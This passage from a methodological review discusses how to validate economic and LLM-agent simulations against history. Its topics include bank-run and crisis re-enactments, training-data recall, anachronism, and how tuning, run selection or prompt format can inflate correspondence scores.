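Fagiolo and colleagues object that the model follows the history of one company rather than a whole industry. They also consider a single matching run a weak test, because it may not be typical of the model. Their most serious objection is that many combinations of parameters could produce the same history, so a match doesn't identify the correct combination. In the 2001 paper, for example, strong customer loyalty leads to a dominant mainframe firm, but a market that rewards merit can do so too, because early success pays for research that brings further success.

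They also doubt that anyone can construct a meaningful alternative history, such as a PC market without IBM, because the structure of an economy changes as it develops. Even the real history may be in dispute. They propose that modellers draw on large collections of case studies, and borrow Jerry Silverberg's analogy that science should explain how leaves fall from trees in general, not how one particular leaf fell.

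*History friendly models* (2019), a retrospective by Capone, Malerba and colleagues, comes closest to a reply. They say that history-friendly modellers typically analyse averages over many runs, and they recommend sensitivity analysis. They consider alternative histories "tricky" but necessary for checking causal claims. They also address the worry about too many possible settings, arguing that historical evidence narrows the choice.

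One new experiment in the retrospective tests such a choice. The computer model starts with six firms because few firms tried to enter the early industry. Capone and colleagues varied this number from 6 to 100 and ran the model repeatedly for each value. A dominant mainframe firm emerged every time, so that part of the match does not depend on starting with six. But when there were many early firms, the eventual leader was more often a newcomer that used microprocessors from the start, so the survival of a firm like IBM depends partly on the starting number.

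Economists have since built history-friendly models of pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, mobile phones and other industries. These are evidence that the method can be applied widely, but they do not test the model of the computer industry on new cases, because most of the industries have their own model with its own rules.

Fagiolo and colleagues also discuss an approach by Werker and Brenner that deals more directly with the problem of many possible settings. The modeller gives a parameter a wide range where good data are lacking, runs the simulation across all the ranges, keeps the settings that agree best with the record, and looks for what they have in common. A feature that all of them share is more credible than a feature of one hand-picked setting. Brenner and Murmann (2017) build on this approach in *Using Simulation Experiments to Test Historical Explanations* to study why German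 firms overtook British and French ones in synthetic dyes before the First World War. According to Capone and colleagues' summary, the strength and responsiveness of German universities mattered more than the existing stock of skills or the late introduction of patents.

### What the bank-run simulation tested

Rajan and Ruaño's simulation of March 2023 reproduced the order in which the banks failed. Its inputs already pointed strongly towards that order:

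| Input | Silicon Valley Bank | First Republic | Regional bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deposits without insurance | 93% | 68% | 40% |
| Initial index of default risk | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Value recovered when the bank sells assets in a hurry | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Share withdrawn before regulators seize the bank | 25% | 35% | 40% |

Every row makes Silicon Valley Bank the most fragile and the regional bank the safest. The first two figures for uninsured deposits come from official reviews. Rajan and Ruaño chose most of the other inputs themselves, and they state that they set the default risks to encode the intended order. They based Silicon Valley Bank's seizure threshold on its real outflow of 9 March, about 24 per cent of deposits. They also scripted Silicon Valley Bank's default risk to drift upwards and then jump, and First Republic to receive a rescue deposit at a fixed point. With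 all the links between banks switched off, Silicon Valley Bank still failed and First Republic never did.

The more open question was whether the trouble would spread to First Republic and spare the regional bank. First Republic failed in 20 per cent of runs when the only link was depositors who held accounts at both banks. The share rose to 65 per cent when depositors also influenced each other through a social network, and to 85 per cent when news of Silicon Valley Bank's distress also spread between banks. These results are useful for understanding the model, but Rajan and Ruaño tuned the links with Twitter data from the crisis itself, in which activity about First Republic and Silicon Valley Bank had already risen together.

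The regional bank's survival was an even weaker test. To represent a safe bank, Rajan and Ruaño looked for one whose finances resembled First Republic's but whose Twitter activity barely reacted to Silicon Valley Bank. They then set the spread of bad news to this bank 80 per cent lower than to First Republic. It survived all 20 runs at these settings.

The amounts withdrawn also depend heavily on the environment. In the full run with language-model depositors, Silicon Valley Bank lost 30 per cent of its deposits and First Republic lost 40 per cent. The program caps withdrawals at 10 per cent of initial deposits per round. Three rounds at the cap take Silicon Valley Bank past its threshold of 25 per cent, and four take First Republic past its threshold of 35 per cent, so the cap and the thresholds alone could produce both totals. The timing did not match the real events. A simulation run covers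 about eight days, but First Republic survived until 1 May, more than seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

Rajan and Ruaño had better evidence for the depositors' behaviour because it came from outside the crisis. In a laboratory experiment, people chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early or wait. The team gave GPT-4.1 mini the same choices. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model moved towards the safer one, and it withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was highest. People had followed the same pattern, although their choices varied more. Nobody had trained the model on this experiment, but the data influenced the design slightly, because Rajan and Ruaño dropped a prompt with worked examples that fitted worse.

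But the depositors in the simulated run receive a different prompt. The published single-bank version tells them that they are more likely to withdraw if default risk is high, their neighbours are worried or many people withdrew in the last round. It also warns uninsured depositors that they would probably lose most or all of their money if the bank failed. These instructions may explain much of the gap in withdrawal rates between uninsured depositors (81.3 per cent) and insured ones (34.5 per cent). The laboratory test also does little to support the order of failures, because Rajan and Ruaño obtained the same order when they replaced the language model with a simple formula.

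### The banks that didn't fail

Rajan and Ruaño cite payments data showing that 22 banks had run-like outflows in March 2023. Most of these banks survived. The researchers suggest testing their model on this group, which would be much harder than putting three banks in the right order.

Historical cases tend to enter the literature because something dramatic happened. Capone and colleagues say they chose episodes partly for their importance to economic growth and the transformation of industries. Testing against such cases favours simulations that produce dramatic outcomes too readily. Suppose the same rumour reaches 100 banks and three fail. A simulation in which every bank fails would match all three famous cases and be wrong about the other 97. Researchers who simulate a bank run should therefore also simulate similar banks that suffered no run, and should select them before looking at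 how well they fared. For the crisis of 1914, a natural comparison is the Moroccan crisis of 1911, which involved several of the same powers and ended without a general war. Brenner and Murmann include a non-event of this kind in their study of dyes, where they also examine why the United States never gained a large market share despite its large home demand.

Non-events are harder to simulate because they leave less detailed records. Rajan and Ruaño took the two failed banks' shares of uninsured deposits from official reviews, while the 40 per cent for the regional bank is an assumed typical value. An inquiry into a failure looks for its causes, so its report is likely to give more space to warnings that managers ignored than to depositors who heard the rumours and stayed. If a team takes both its rules and its rubric from that report, the simulation can score well by repeating the inquiry's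 theory of what went wrong.

Historians may also undercount the companies that tried to build a computer and gave up, because those companies left fewer records than IBM did. This could matter for the computer-industry model, because the number of early firms affects whether the first leader keeps its lead.

Even systematic data reflect what someone thought worth collecting. Fagiolo and colleagues point out that national figures on household consumption and business investment first appeared alongside Keynesian economics, which needed them. The bank-run study's tweet dataset included only posts that mentioned Silicon Valley Bank. Rajan and Ruaño acknowledge that this makes their estimates rough, particularly for the link between First Republic and the regional bank.

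### Calibrating on a quiet period

Calibrating on the ordinary period before an event can be useful because it leaves the event itself for testing. Hut and Masoero (2026) tried this in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* In an A/B test, a company randomly shows users one of two versions of something, such as a banner, and compares what they do. For each of 67 past marketing tests from a large online retailer, Hut and Masoero gave 1,000 agents the profiles of real customers and simulated whether each agent would click on each version. The simulation greatly exaggerated the effects.

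For 16 of the tests, the researchers added a calibration step. They simulated clicks in the period before the test, when all customers saw the existing version and the real clicks were on record. They fitted a curve that turned the simulated clicks into realistic probabilities, then applied it to the simulated test. With the noise in the real measurements subtracted, the squared error fell about 77-fold, so the typical error fell about ninefold.

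This makes the predicted effect sizes much more accurate, but it gives little evidence of whether the simulation can distinguish a good banner from a bad one, because the curve shrinks every effect without changing its direction. For example, if the curve turns a simulated click into a 3 per cent chance of a real click, and a simulated non-click into a 1 per cent chance, a predicted effect of 10 percentage points becomes 10 × (0.03 − 0.01), or 0.2 points.

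When real effects are small, shrinking the predictions toward zero can greatly reduce the error by itself. If the true effect is 1 point and the raw prediction is 9, the squared error is 64. Always predicting no effect gives a squared error of 1, which is 64 times smaller and requires no knowledge of the banners.

Before calibration, the simulation predicted the right direction in 70 per cent of the 67 tests. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57 per cent. The real results were so noisy that repeating a test would give the same direction only 69 per cent of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70 per cent is not clear evidence that the simulation can predict direction.

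A team simulating a bank run could use the same method, using data from the months before the first rumour to set the normal rate of withdrawals. This would correct agents that withdraw too often in normal times but give little information about how they behave in a panic, so the run itself would still be a demanding test.

### Bad settings or a bad design?

If a simulation fits poorly, its builders may have chosen the wrong settings, or the design may lack something that no settings can supply. *Model Capacity Frontier* (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026) proposes a way to tell these apart. The builders first decide which settings are admissible, using theory, earlier research or measurements independent of the scores. They then run the simulation with many combinations of these settings and record several kinds of error for each. They discard a combination if another is at least as good on every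 measure and better on at least one. The remaining combinations form the frontier, which shows the best trade-offs they have found for that design.

Zhao and colleagues list three signs of a design fault. The best settings may lie at the edge of the allowed range, one kind of error may stay almost the same whatever the settings, or the agents may have no action that could produce the missing behaviour. The last is the easiest to recognise. In the scored run, the invented provincial bank stayed open when it should have suspended payments. If the program doesn't let the directors suspend payments, adjusting how fast rumours spread won't fix this.

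Zhao and colleagues tried the method on the crowd leaving a university graduation ceremony in a stadium. They simulated about 12,300 people and compared the results with video from the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies on three measures: how many people were in a central area over time, where they stood, and which way they walked. The admissible settings included an average preferred walking speed of 1.0 to 1.6 metres per second.

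The first design was a conventional crowd model. Adding a language model to make higher-level decisions improved the direction of movement but worsened the other two measures. A revised language-model layer improved the numbers over time, recovered the accuracy of people's positions, and kept much of the gain in direction. If the team had compared only one chosen setting of each design, it might have reached the opposite conclusion about whether an addition helped.

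The same approach could have helped with the simulated farmers who maximised profit. If the modellers had tried the full range of plausible parameter settings and none had fitted, they would have had stronger grounds for thinking the model's design was wrong, though not for singling out the assumption that farmers maximise profit.

A frontier is reliable only if the search behind it is thorough. If the team tries too few combinations, it may miss good settings and unfairly blame the design. Some settings will also look good by luck if each combination is run too few times. Zhao and colleagues guard against fitting the quirks of one ceremony by calculating each error separately for the two years and keeping the larger one, so a setting has to work for both. But both years helped determine the frontier, so neither is held-out data, and a proper test would need a third ceremony.

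## Does a language model match the record because it has read it?

The training data of a language model that plays Kennedy in a simulation include many accounts of what Kennedy did. Encyclopedias, memoirs, textbooks and film reviews retell the Cuban Missile Crisis, and most mention its peaceful ending. Training teaches the model to predict how such texts continue. If the prompt contains an American president, a photographed missile site and a date in October 1962, a naval blockade is a likely continuation whether or not the simulated situation justifies one. The run may then match the record because the agents are reproducing it. The training data also include historians' explanations, so the model can generate convincing reasons for each reproduced decision.

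Besides recall, training text can distort a simulation in two ways. An agent may recognise the experiment, infer that the researcher is looking for herd behaviour, for example, and produce it. It may also apply present-day assumptions to the past, as when a simulated American depositor in 1907 expects the government to insure the account. Recall tends to raise a correspondence score, while anachronism usually lowers it. Recognising the experiment pushes behaviour towards the published theory, whether or not people behaved that way.

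### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy for recall is to tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions were about events that happened before any model's training data ended, and the rest were about events after every model's data ended. The paper scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

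If the instruction had worked fully, the models would have forecast both groups of events equally well, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap in accuracy. It closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. This is a problem for validation against historical cases, which are often famous political events.

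The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, about events in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had 0.204. On events that neither model's training data covered, GPT-5.1 forecast slightly better, so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from training on the outcomes.

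A researcher can't rule out recall by searching a run log for remarks about the future. With the instruction in place, over 98 per cent of the models' written reasoning contained no later facts. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later facts least but had the largest remaining gaps.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 studies of simulated societies against six principles, whose initials give the paper its name:

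| Principle | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | Identical agents with different names |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | Telling one agent that ten others chose A |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of their experience | Agents that only rephrase the last message |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not dictate the behaviour under study | An order to show confirmation bias |
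| Unawareness | Agents cannot infer the hypothesis | A prompt that copies a textbook experiment |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on human data | Comparison with a theoretical model alone |

Zhou and colleagues could evaluate 34 of the studies, and only three met all six principles. To test whether agents would be unaware of a study's purpose, they showed the instructions from each study to five language models and asked what the researchers were investigating. The models answered correctly in 47.6 per cent of cases. The models also classified 65.3 per cent of the prompts as steering the agents excessively. That figure is probably too high because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the models often misclassified ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

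The audit's summary table marks Hua and colleagues' simulation of the world wars as failing on unawareness, but the results for each model seem to show that none of the five identified the simulation's purpose. It is therefore hard to tell from the audit whether disguising the countries' names helped.

Zhou and colleagues then reran five of the studies under stricter conditions. In a simulation of fake news, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent when the team removed an instruction to show confirmation bias from the prompt. In a game where agents pass a message down a chain, the message drifted faster without the original instruction to be accurate. In a study of herd behaviour, agents changed their answers less often when they had to learn the majority view from conversation instead of reading a tally. But stricter conditions did not always weaken the result.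 When agents chose friends after talking to them instead of from a list of friend counts, the network they formed looked more like real Twitter data.

The fifth study concerned social balance, the theory that groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent under the stricter conditions. In the original version, agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning, which is strong evidence that they recognised the experiment. The team hid the theory by no longer telling each agent how the other two felt about each other, so agents had to infer this from conversation. People who don't know who their friends' enemies are would also find it hard to form balanced groups. The fall therefore combines the effects of hiding the theory and hiding the relationships.

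### Changing the payoffs to expose recall

Recognising an experiment need not change how an agent behaves in it. This point is central to a dispute over the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, each picks a name, and both earn points if the names match. Flint Ashery and colleagues had reported that language-model agents develop shared conventions this way without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's rules to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many also predicted that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the reported behaviour could not be distinguished from recall of published research. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally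 equivalent to data leakage"*, accept that training data may spoil some experiments but deny that it rules out emergent behaviour.

A researcher can test for recall by changing a familiar game so that its payoffs no longer reward the familiar behaviour. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this with a tool called SILICA, which runs five classic experiments in four versions: the original, one with a new cover story, one with a new cover story and different numbers, and one with payoffs that reward different behaviour.

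In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In SILICA's altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any lower offer earns more than accepting it. Bin Tareaf gave 12 models the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points. One model, R1-Distill, rejected offers up to 37 and accepted 40 or more, as the new payoffs require. Two others moved their cut-off in the right direction, two moved it the wrong way, three did not move it, and three had no clear cut-off. Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill as a success. This seems too strict in the case of Qwen2.5-7B, whose cut-off rose from 33 to 40, because the responder gets 40 points whether it accepts or rejects an offer of exactly 40.

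The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, looks most like it is recalling the record. It had no cut-off in the ordinary game. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cut-off was near the human one instead of the one implied by the payoffs. Recall does not explain every failure, however, because Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40, which resembles neither human behaviour nor a response to the payoffs.

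Two other SILICA results suggest that a model does not automatically reproduce a finding it has read about. First, whether a model could name the experiment did not predict how it behaved, which weakens the argument that a model that recognises an experiment must be reciting its result. The second result comes from public-goods games, where players decide how much to put into a shared pot. People typically start by giving about half and then give less each round, which is among the best-known findings in experimental economics. Eight of 11 models matched the human starting level, but none matched the final level, and only one gave less over time.

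Bin Tareaf also had to withdraw the explanation that agents in the naming game were recalling its solution. Agents running on several models had agreed from their first meeting, always on the first name in the list, but every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, agents on five of these models still converged on a shared name, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of about 50. The agents did negotiate, but they also shared a preference for certain names, so both sides of the dispute were partly right.

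The 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and only R1-Distill had been trained to reason, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

### Present-day assumptions in past settings

Anachronism is hard to measure because nobody alive can say with authority how a writer of 1910 would have answered a new question. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, used expert readers and passages from books of 1905–1914. They chose subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that doctors then often blamed on a fungus. Readers saw the real passage beside three model answers and tried to pick the real one.

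They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's answer 10 per cent of the time. A smaller version of GPT-4o did better, at 30 per cent, after the team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on about 200 period passages, which cost $29.50. Prompting worked less well. In a separate test of style, showing GPT-4o twenty sample passages brought its writing no closer to the period than showing it one. Some answers remarked on what was "not yet known" in 1914.

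Newer models are much better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. On tasks such as writing a passage that a particular kind of author might have published, GPT-4o scored 26 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where real period answers average 90. When GPT-6 Astra writes in the style of a given year, a program trained to date texts usually places the result within four years of that year.

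The models still tend to exaggerate. They put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where they don't belong and make female characters unusually pious. In a crisis simulation, the same tendency could turn a cautious general into a caricature of a hawk, and a scorer who checked only the period language would miss it.

### Disguising or altering the case

Changing names and dates is easy, but the structure of an episode can still identify it. An agent that reads about a murdered heir, two rival alliances and an ultimatum to a small neighbour may well think of 1914. Barrie and Törnberg expect disguises to fail for games for the same reason. A heavier disguise also removes facts that the real leaders knew, such as geography and earlier wars, which the researcher then has to supply in a profile. To test a disguise, a researcher can ask the model outside the run to name the episode and say what happened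 next. A wrong answer is some evidence that the disguise works, but not proof, because knowledge of an outcome can affect a forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

Another option is to choose an episode that few people have written about. For *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors, then checked for memorisation by blanking out names in passages from 16 of the books. The names were too obscure to guess. Four models made 240 attempts to fill them in and got none right. But an obscure case has usually left fewer records to score a simulation against.

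Altering a decisive fact tests whether agents respond to their situation. In *From Script to Stage*, the simulated missile crisis ended in fighting when Kennedy was made a hardliner, so the agents were not bound to repeat the peaceful ending, though the instruction to take a hard line may itself have dictated the change. SILICA's payoffs determine which offers an agent should reject, but an altered history has no known right answer. No record shows what Khrushchev would have done if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites, so researchers can check whether the agents' behaviour changes in a plausible direction, but not whether it changes by the right amount.

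Researchers can also try to remove the knowledge from the model. Wilkens (2026) reviews such methods in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* and finds them inadequate for alternative histories. Editing works mainly on single facts. In a benchmark, Maini and colleagues found no method that makes a model behave as if it had never learned the material. Removing knowledge of the First World War would also require removing what the model learned from the war's traces in most of what people have written since.

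### Events the model has not read about

A model cannot have memorised an event that happened after its training data ended. Kozlowski and colleagues used this fact to test GPT-3, whose training text stopped in October 2019. According to Wilkens, the model reproduced the partisan differences in Americans' views on COVID-19 policy in 84 per cent of cases. Its training text contained nothing about the pandemic, so it must have drawn on earlier political attitudes.

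Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested language models on the Middle East war that broke out at the end of February 2026. They picked 11 moments from its first days, wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, and gave each model only the news published up to that moment. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about political signals among many parties, and they moved from expecting quick containment to expecting a long conflict. The study tests models as analysts, because no agents play the governments or respond to each other, but a simulation could start from the same news.

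The design still lets in some hindsight because the team chose the moments after they had happened, partly by asking five people in the region which ones they remembered most vividly. A list of turning points chosen this way can hint at what will matter next. Writing the questions before the events would avoid this.

Recent events are also hard to use as historical cases because the record is incomplete, secret decisions may stay secret for decades, and in March 2026 the war had no outcome to compare with. Fewer recent events remain usable as each new model is trained on later text. A fair comparison of several models needs events that happened after the latest training cutoff among them.

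### Models that have read only old text

Some researchers train models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. According to an article on the news site The Decoder, the model's output describes a second world war as unlikely. Yet its output also includes some details of that war, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because later text had got into the training data. This can happen when a library misdates a book or an old book has a modern introduction.

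Training a model only on old text makes it much less capable. The software used to scan old books makes many errors. In Levine and colleagues' tests, training on raw scans was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or 70 per cent after simple cleaning. Talkie also does worse than a model of the same design trained on modern web text, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to train Talkie for conversation, which brought back some modern influence. On *Chronologic*'s writing tasks, this conversational version scored 32.9, less than half of GPT-5.6's score. The version without conversational training led the openly available models on another test, which measures the probability a model assigns to real period answers compared with false ones.

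The cut-off date also has to suit the case. Talkie's training text covers the First World War, so it cannot give a blind re-enactment of 1914. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) could, since its training text stops before the war, though its English sources would cover opinion in London better than opinion in Belgrade. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a Polish model trained on text from before 1918, also lists a family of models called Ranke-4B with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. A team could use such a family to run the same crisis on a model whose training text stops before it and on one whose text covers it.

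A comparison between an old-text model and a modern one is hard to interpret unless the two differ only in their training cut-off. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Those who interacted with Talkie became less inclined to believe that people were more moral in the past. Yakura and colleagues caution that this result does not reveal what people in 1930 believed, and that no available model differs from Talkie only in its cut-off. Re-enactments have the same problem. If Talkie matched the record of a 1930s crisis less well than GPT-5.5 did, this could be because it had not read about the outcome or because it is a weaker model.

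### When knowledge of history makes agents more realistic

Real leaders knew history too. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about the outbreak of war in 1914, so an agent that plays him should know about 1914 but not how the Cuban missile crisis ended. Research findings can also shape people's behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

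Underwood and colleagues suggest that knowledge of later periods may even help a model portray the past, because the model can use the differences between two periods to detect its own mistakes. In their tests, reasoning models picked the real answer over their own poor one 71 to 84 per cent of the time. They think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reason about the past rather than models with no knowledge of the present.

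A language model that has read the historical record can still be useful for teaching and training. A student who questions a simulated minister, or an official who rehearses a bank run, benefits from agents with detailed knowledge of the period and its institutions, and nobody treats reaching the historical outcome as a discovery. But recall can do harm if the trainee tries something new and the agents keep acting as their historical counterparts did.

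The defence fails when a team uses the match as evidence for an explanation. Suppose the team claims that a private channel between the two governments prevented war in 1962. If the model learned the outcome from its training data, its agents may avoid war with or without the channel, so the match does not support the claim. Nor does such a match show that the model can forecast, because its training data cannot include the outcome of a future crisis.

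## How can tuning raise the score without improving the simulation?

Even if the language model wasn't trained on any account of the crisis, a team can reach a high score by adjusting the simulation until it matches the rubric. Some adjustments make the simulation more like the real episode, but if the gain disappears on behaviour the rubric left out, or on another case, the team has overfitted to the rubric. An honest team can overfit without noticing if it makes one reasonable change at a time and keeps whatever scores better.

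### Keeping the best of many attempts

Suppose a rubric has ten yes/no items, and a run meets each of them with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that one run scores 9 or 10 is:

10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ = 0.0403 + 0.0060 = 0.0464

Now suppose the team writes 50 versions of the agents' prompts, all equally good, and runs each one once. The chance that at least one version scores 9 or 10 is:

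1 − (1 − 0.0464)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.91

On average, the best of the 50 runs meets 9.2 of the ten items. But the winning version is no better than the rest, so the team should expect it to meet six on a fresh run. Real items are less independent than these. If the panic never starts, for example, most items on a bank-run rubric fail together. Scores therefore vary more from run to run, and luck matters more.

Some versions are usually better than others, so the winner's lead comes from both quality and luck. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the score from a single run varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Then only about a tenth of the winner's lead over the average is likely to be real. If the team runs each version 20 times and compares the averages, about two-thirds of the lead is likely to be real.

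*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows the same effect. Cummins had language models answer two psychological questionnaires in place of 85 real people, using 252 combinations of model, settings, prompt format and personal details. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest to the human result, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). With only the temperature raised to 1.5, the correlation was −0.18.

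Cummins also repeatedly split the real people into two halves and tested whether the simulated data or the second half came closer to the correlation in the first. In an average split, 45 per cent of the combinations came closer than the second half did. At least one combination did so in 99.7 per cent of splits, so a researcher who reported only the best one could almost always claim to have outperformed a human sample.

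The combination that did best on one half of the people had an error of 0.003 on that half and 0.381 on the other. About half of that increase came from the real people, whose own correlation differed between the halves (0.165 and 0.357). In a second study with 500 respondents and 66 combinations, the best combination's match with the human data fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Selection therefore does less harm when there is plenty of data. A historical case with ten items and one outcome is more like the smaller first study, although Cummins warns that results from questionnaires may not carry over to simulations with interacting agents.

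### Writing the answers into the prompts

Tuning can also produce gains that do not depend on luck. The scored run of the invented provincial bank earned only 8.5 of 14 points (0.61), partly because the bank stayed open and the government did nothing. If the team tells the directors to suspend payments on day 9, the score rises to 10.5 (0.75). If it also tells the government to guarantee deposits that day, the score reaches 11.5 (0.82). The correction events that FSTS injects when its missile crisis departs from the storyline could raise a score in the same way.

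Repeating the run won't reveal this, because the directors will follow their instruction every time, but checking the run against new items might. The ledgers may show, for example, whether the bank paid small depositors before it closed, or whether money returned after the guarantee. Another test is to change the situation. If a large loan on day 3 ends the panic and the directors still suspend payments on day 9, they are following the instruction.

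Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, deliberately built an extreme example. In their game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. People mostly asked for 17, 18 or 19, while GPT-4o without special instructions asked for 19 in 87 per cent of its answers. Manning and Horton then created ten kinds of agent, each told to always pick a single number, and mixed them in the proportions in which people had chosen those numbers. The mixture matched the human choices perfectly, as it would have for any set of human choices.

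On two variants of the game with different payoffs, people chose differently but the fixed-number agents did not. These agents matched people less well than GPT-4o did without instructions. Other agents were instructed to think a certain number of steps ahead of the opponent. They fit the original game imperfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.3 compared with 2.7 for uninstructed GPT-4o, but they did much better on the variants, at 0.15 and 0.28 compared with 0.93 and 0.95.

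Testing on other players of the original game would not have exposed the fixed-number agents, because those players faced the same payoffs. Likewise, a team that fits its bank-run simulation to half of the depositors and tests it on the other half may still miss a script that works only for that bank.

The three sources of a higher score leave different traces:

| Why the score rose | Fresh runs, same rubric | New items or another case |
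|---|---|---|
| The team picked a lucky run | The gain disappears | There is no gain |
| The team tuned to the rubric | The gain remains | The gain mostly disappears |
| The simulation improved | The gain remains | At least part of the gain remains |

### Changing the rubric or choosing the runs

A team can also raise the score by changing the scoring criteria instead of the simulation. Suppose it reads the bank's run log and makes three revisions. It drops the item about the rival bank, because the simulated bank never asked for a loan. It moves the deadline for central-bank lending from day 4 to day 6, because the real letter may have taken two days to arrive. It lowers the threshold for the second bank's losses from 5 to 3 per cent, because that bank's ledger is incomplete. The score rises from 0.61 to 0.65, then 0.73, then 0.77. Each revision has a sensible reason, but the team looks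 for reasons only where the run lost points, and doesn't ask whether queues at three branches should earn full marks.

Some reasons for dropping an item, such as poor agreement between scorers, do not depend on the result. Dropping items for such a reason is safe if the team applies the same rule to every item, including those on which the simulation does well.

Choosing which runs to report is equally effective. If a team runs one version 20 times and publishes the best run as an illustration, that run will meet 8.7 of ten items on average, though the typical run meets six. Excluding "failed" runs can also raise the score. Suppose 14 runs contain a panic and average 0.75, while six contain none and average 0.25. The overall mean is 0.60, but a team that excludes the six because "the simulation didn't start properly" will report 0.75.

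Researchers who make many separate comparisons can also raise the score by reporting only the best ones. When Liu and colleagues compared language-model participants with people in published experiments, 25 per cent of the individual tests scored above 0.9 for agreement and 31 per cent scored below 0.1. A paper that reported only the best quarter would seem to show nearly perfect agreement.

### How much can a small choice matter?

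A team may make dozens of choices without thinking of them as separate versions. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should vary such choices deliberately and claim no more than the results support, a practice they call a robustness audit.

One of their tests used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Every agent received the same description of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but the format varied between prose, a bulleted list and a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list than when it was prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the choices in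 moral terms increased cooperation, while the format of the game's history made little difference.

A fuller study by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), reports a GPT-5.2 cooperation rate of 98.2 per cent with prose and 23.0 per cent with the list, with a 95 per cent interval of 62 to 88 points for the difference. In the study, interaction between agents enlarged the effect of format for GPT-5.2 and reduced it for DeepSeek. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Testing a prompt on one agent at a time can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a whole simulation.

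Neither paper compares the agents with real people, so we can't tell from the results which format is the most realistic. But the results do show how much a team can change the apparent accuracy of its simulation by choosing a format. If a historical record showed cooperation in about a quarter of the decisions, the simulation would look excellent with the list format and terrible with the prose format.

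A simulation can be sensitive to a setting without being faulty. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social media users with fixed views on AI regulation. When more of the initial connections were between like-minded agents, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54 per cent. Real networks also differ in this way, so Ye and colleagues treat the result as a limit on where the finding applies. By contrast, they treat a change caused by bullet points as evidence that the finding depends on the implementation.

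The two papers disagree about some smaller effects. With GPT-5.2, the first found that showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the separation between camps, and that how often agents were active made no significant difference. The second found the reverse. The first paper did not correct its significance tests for multiple comparisons. Ye and colleagues did in the second, and they also matched random seeds across conditions. Chance may therefore explain part of the disagreement, and an audit needs the same protection against chance findings as the simulation it checks.

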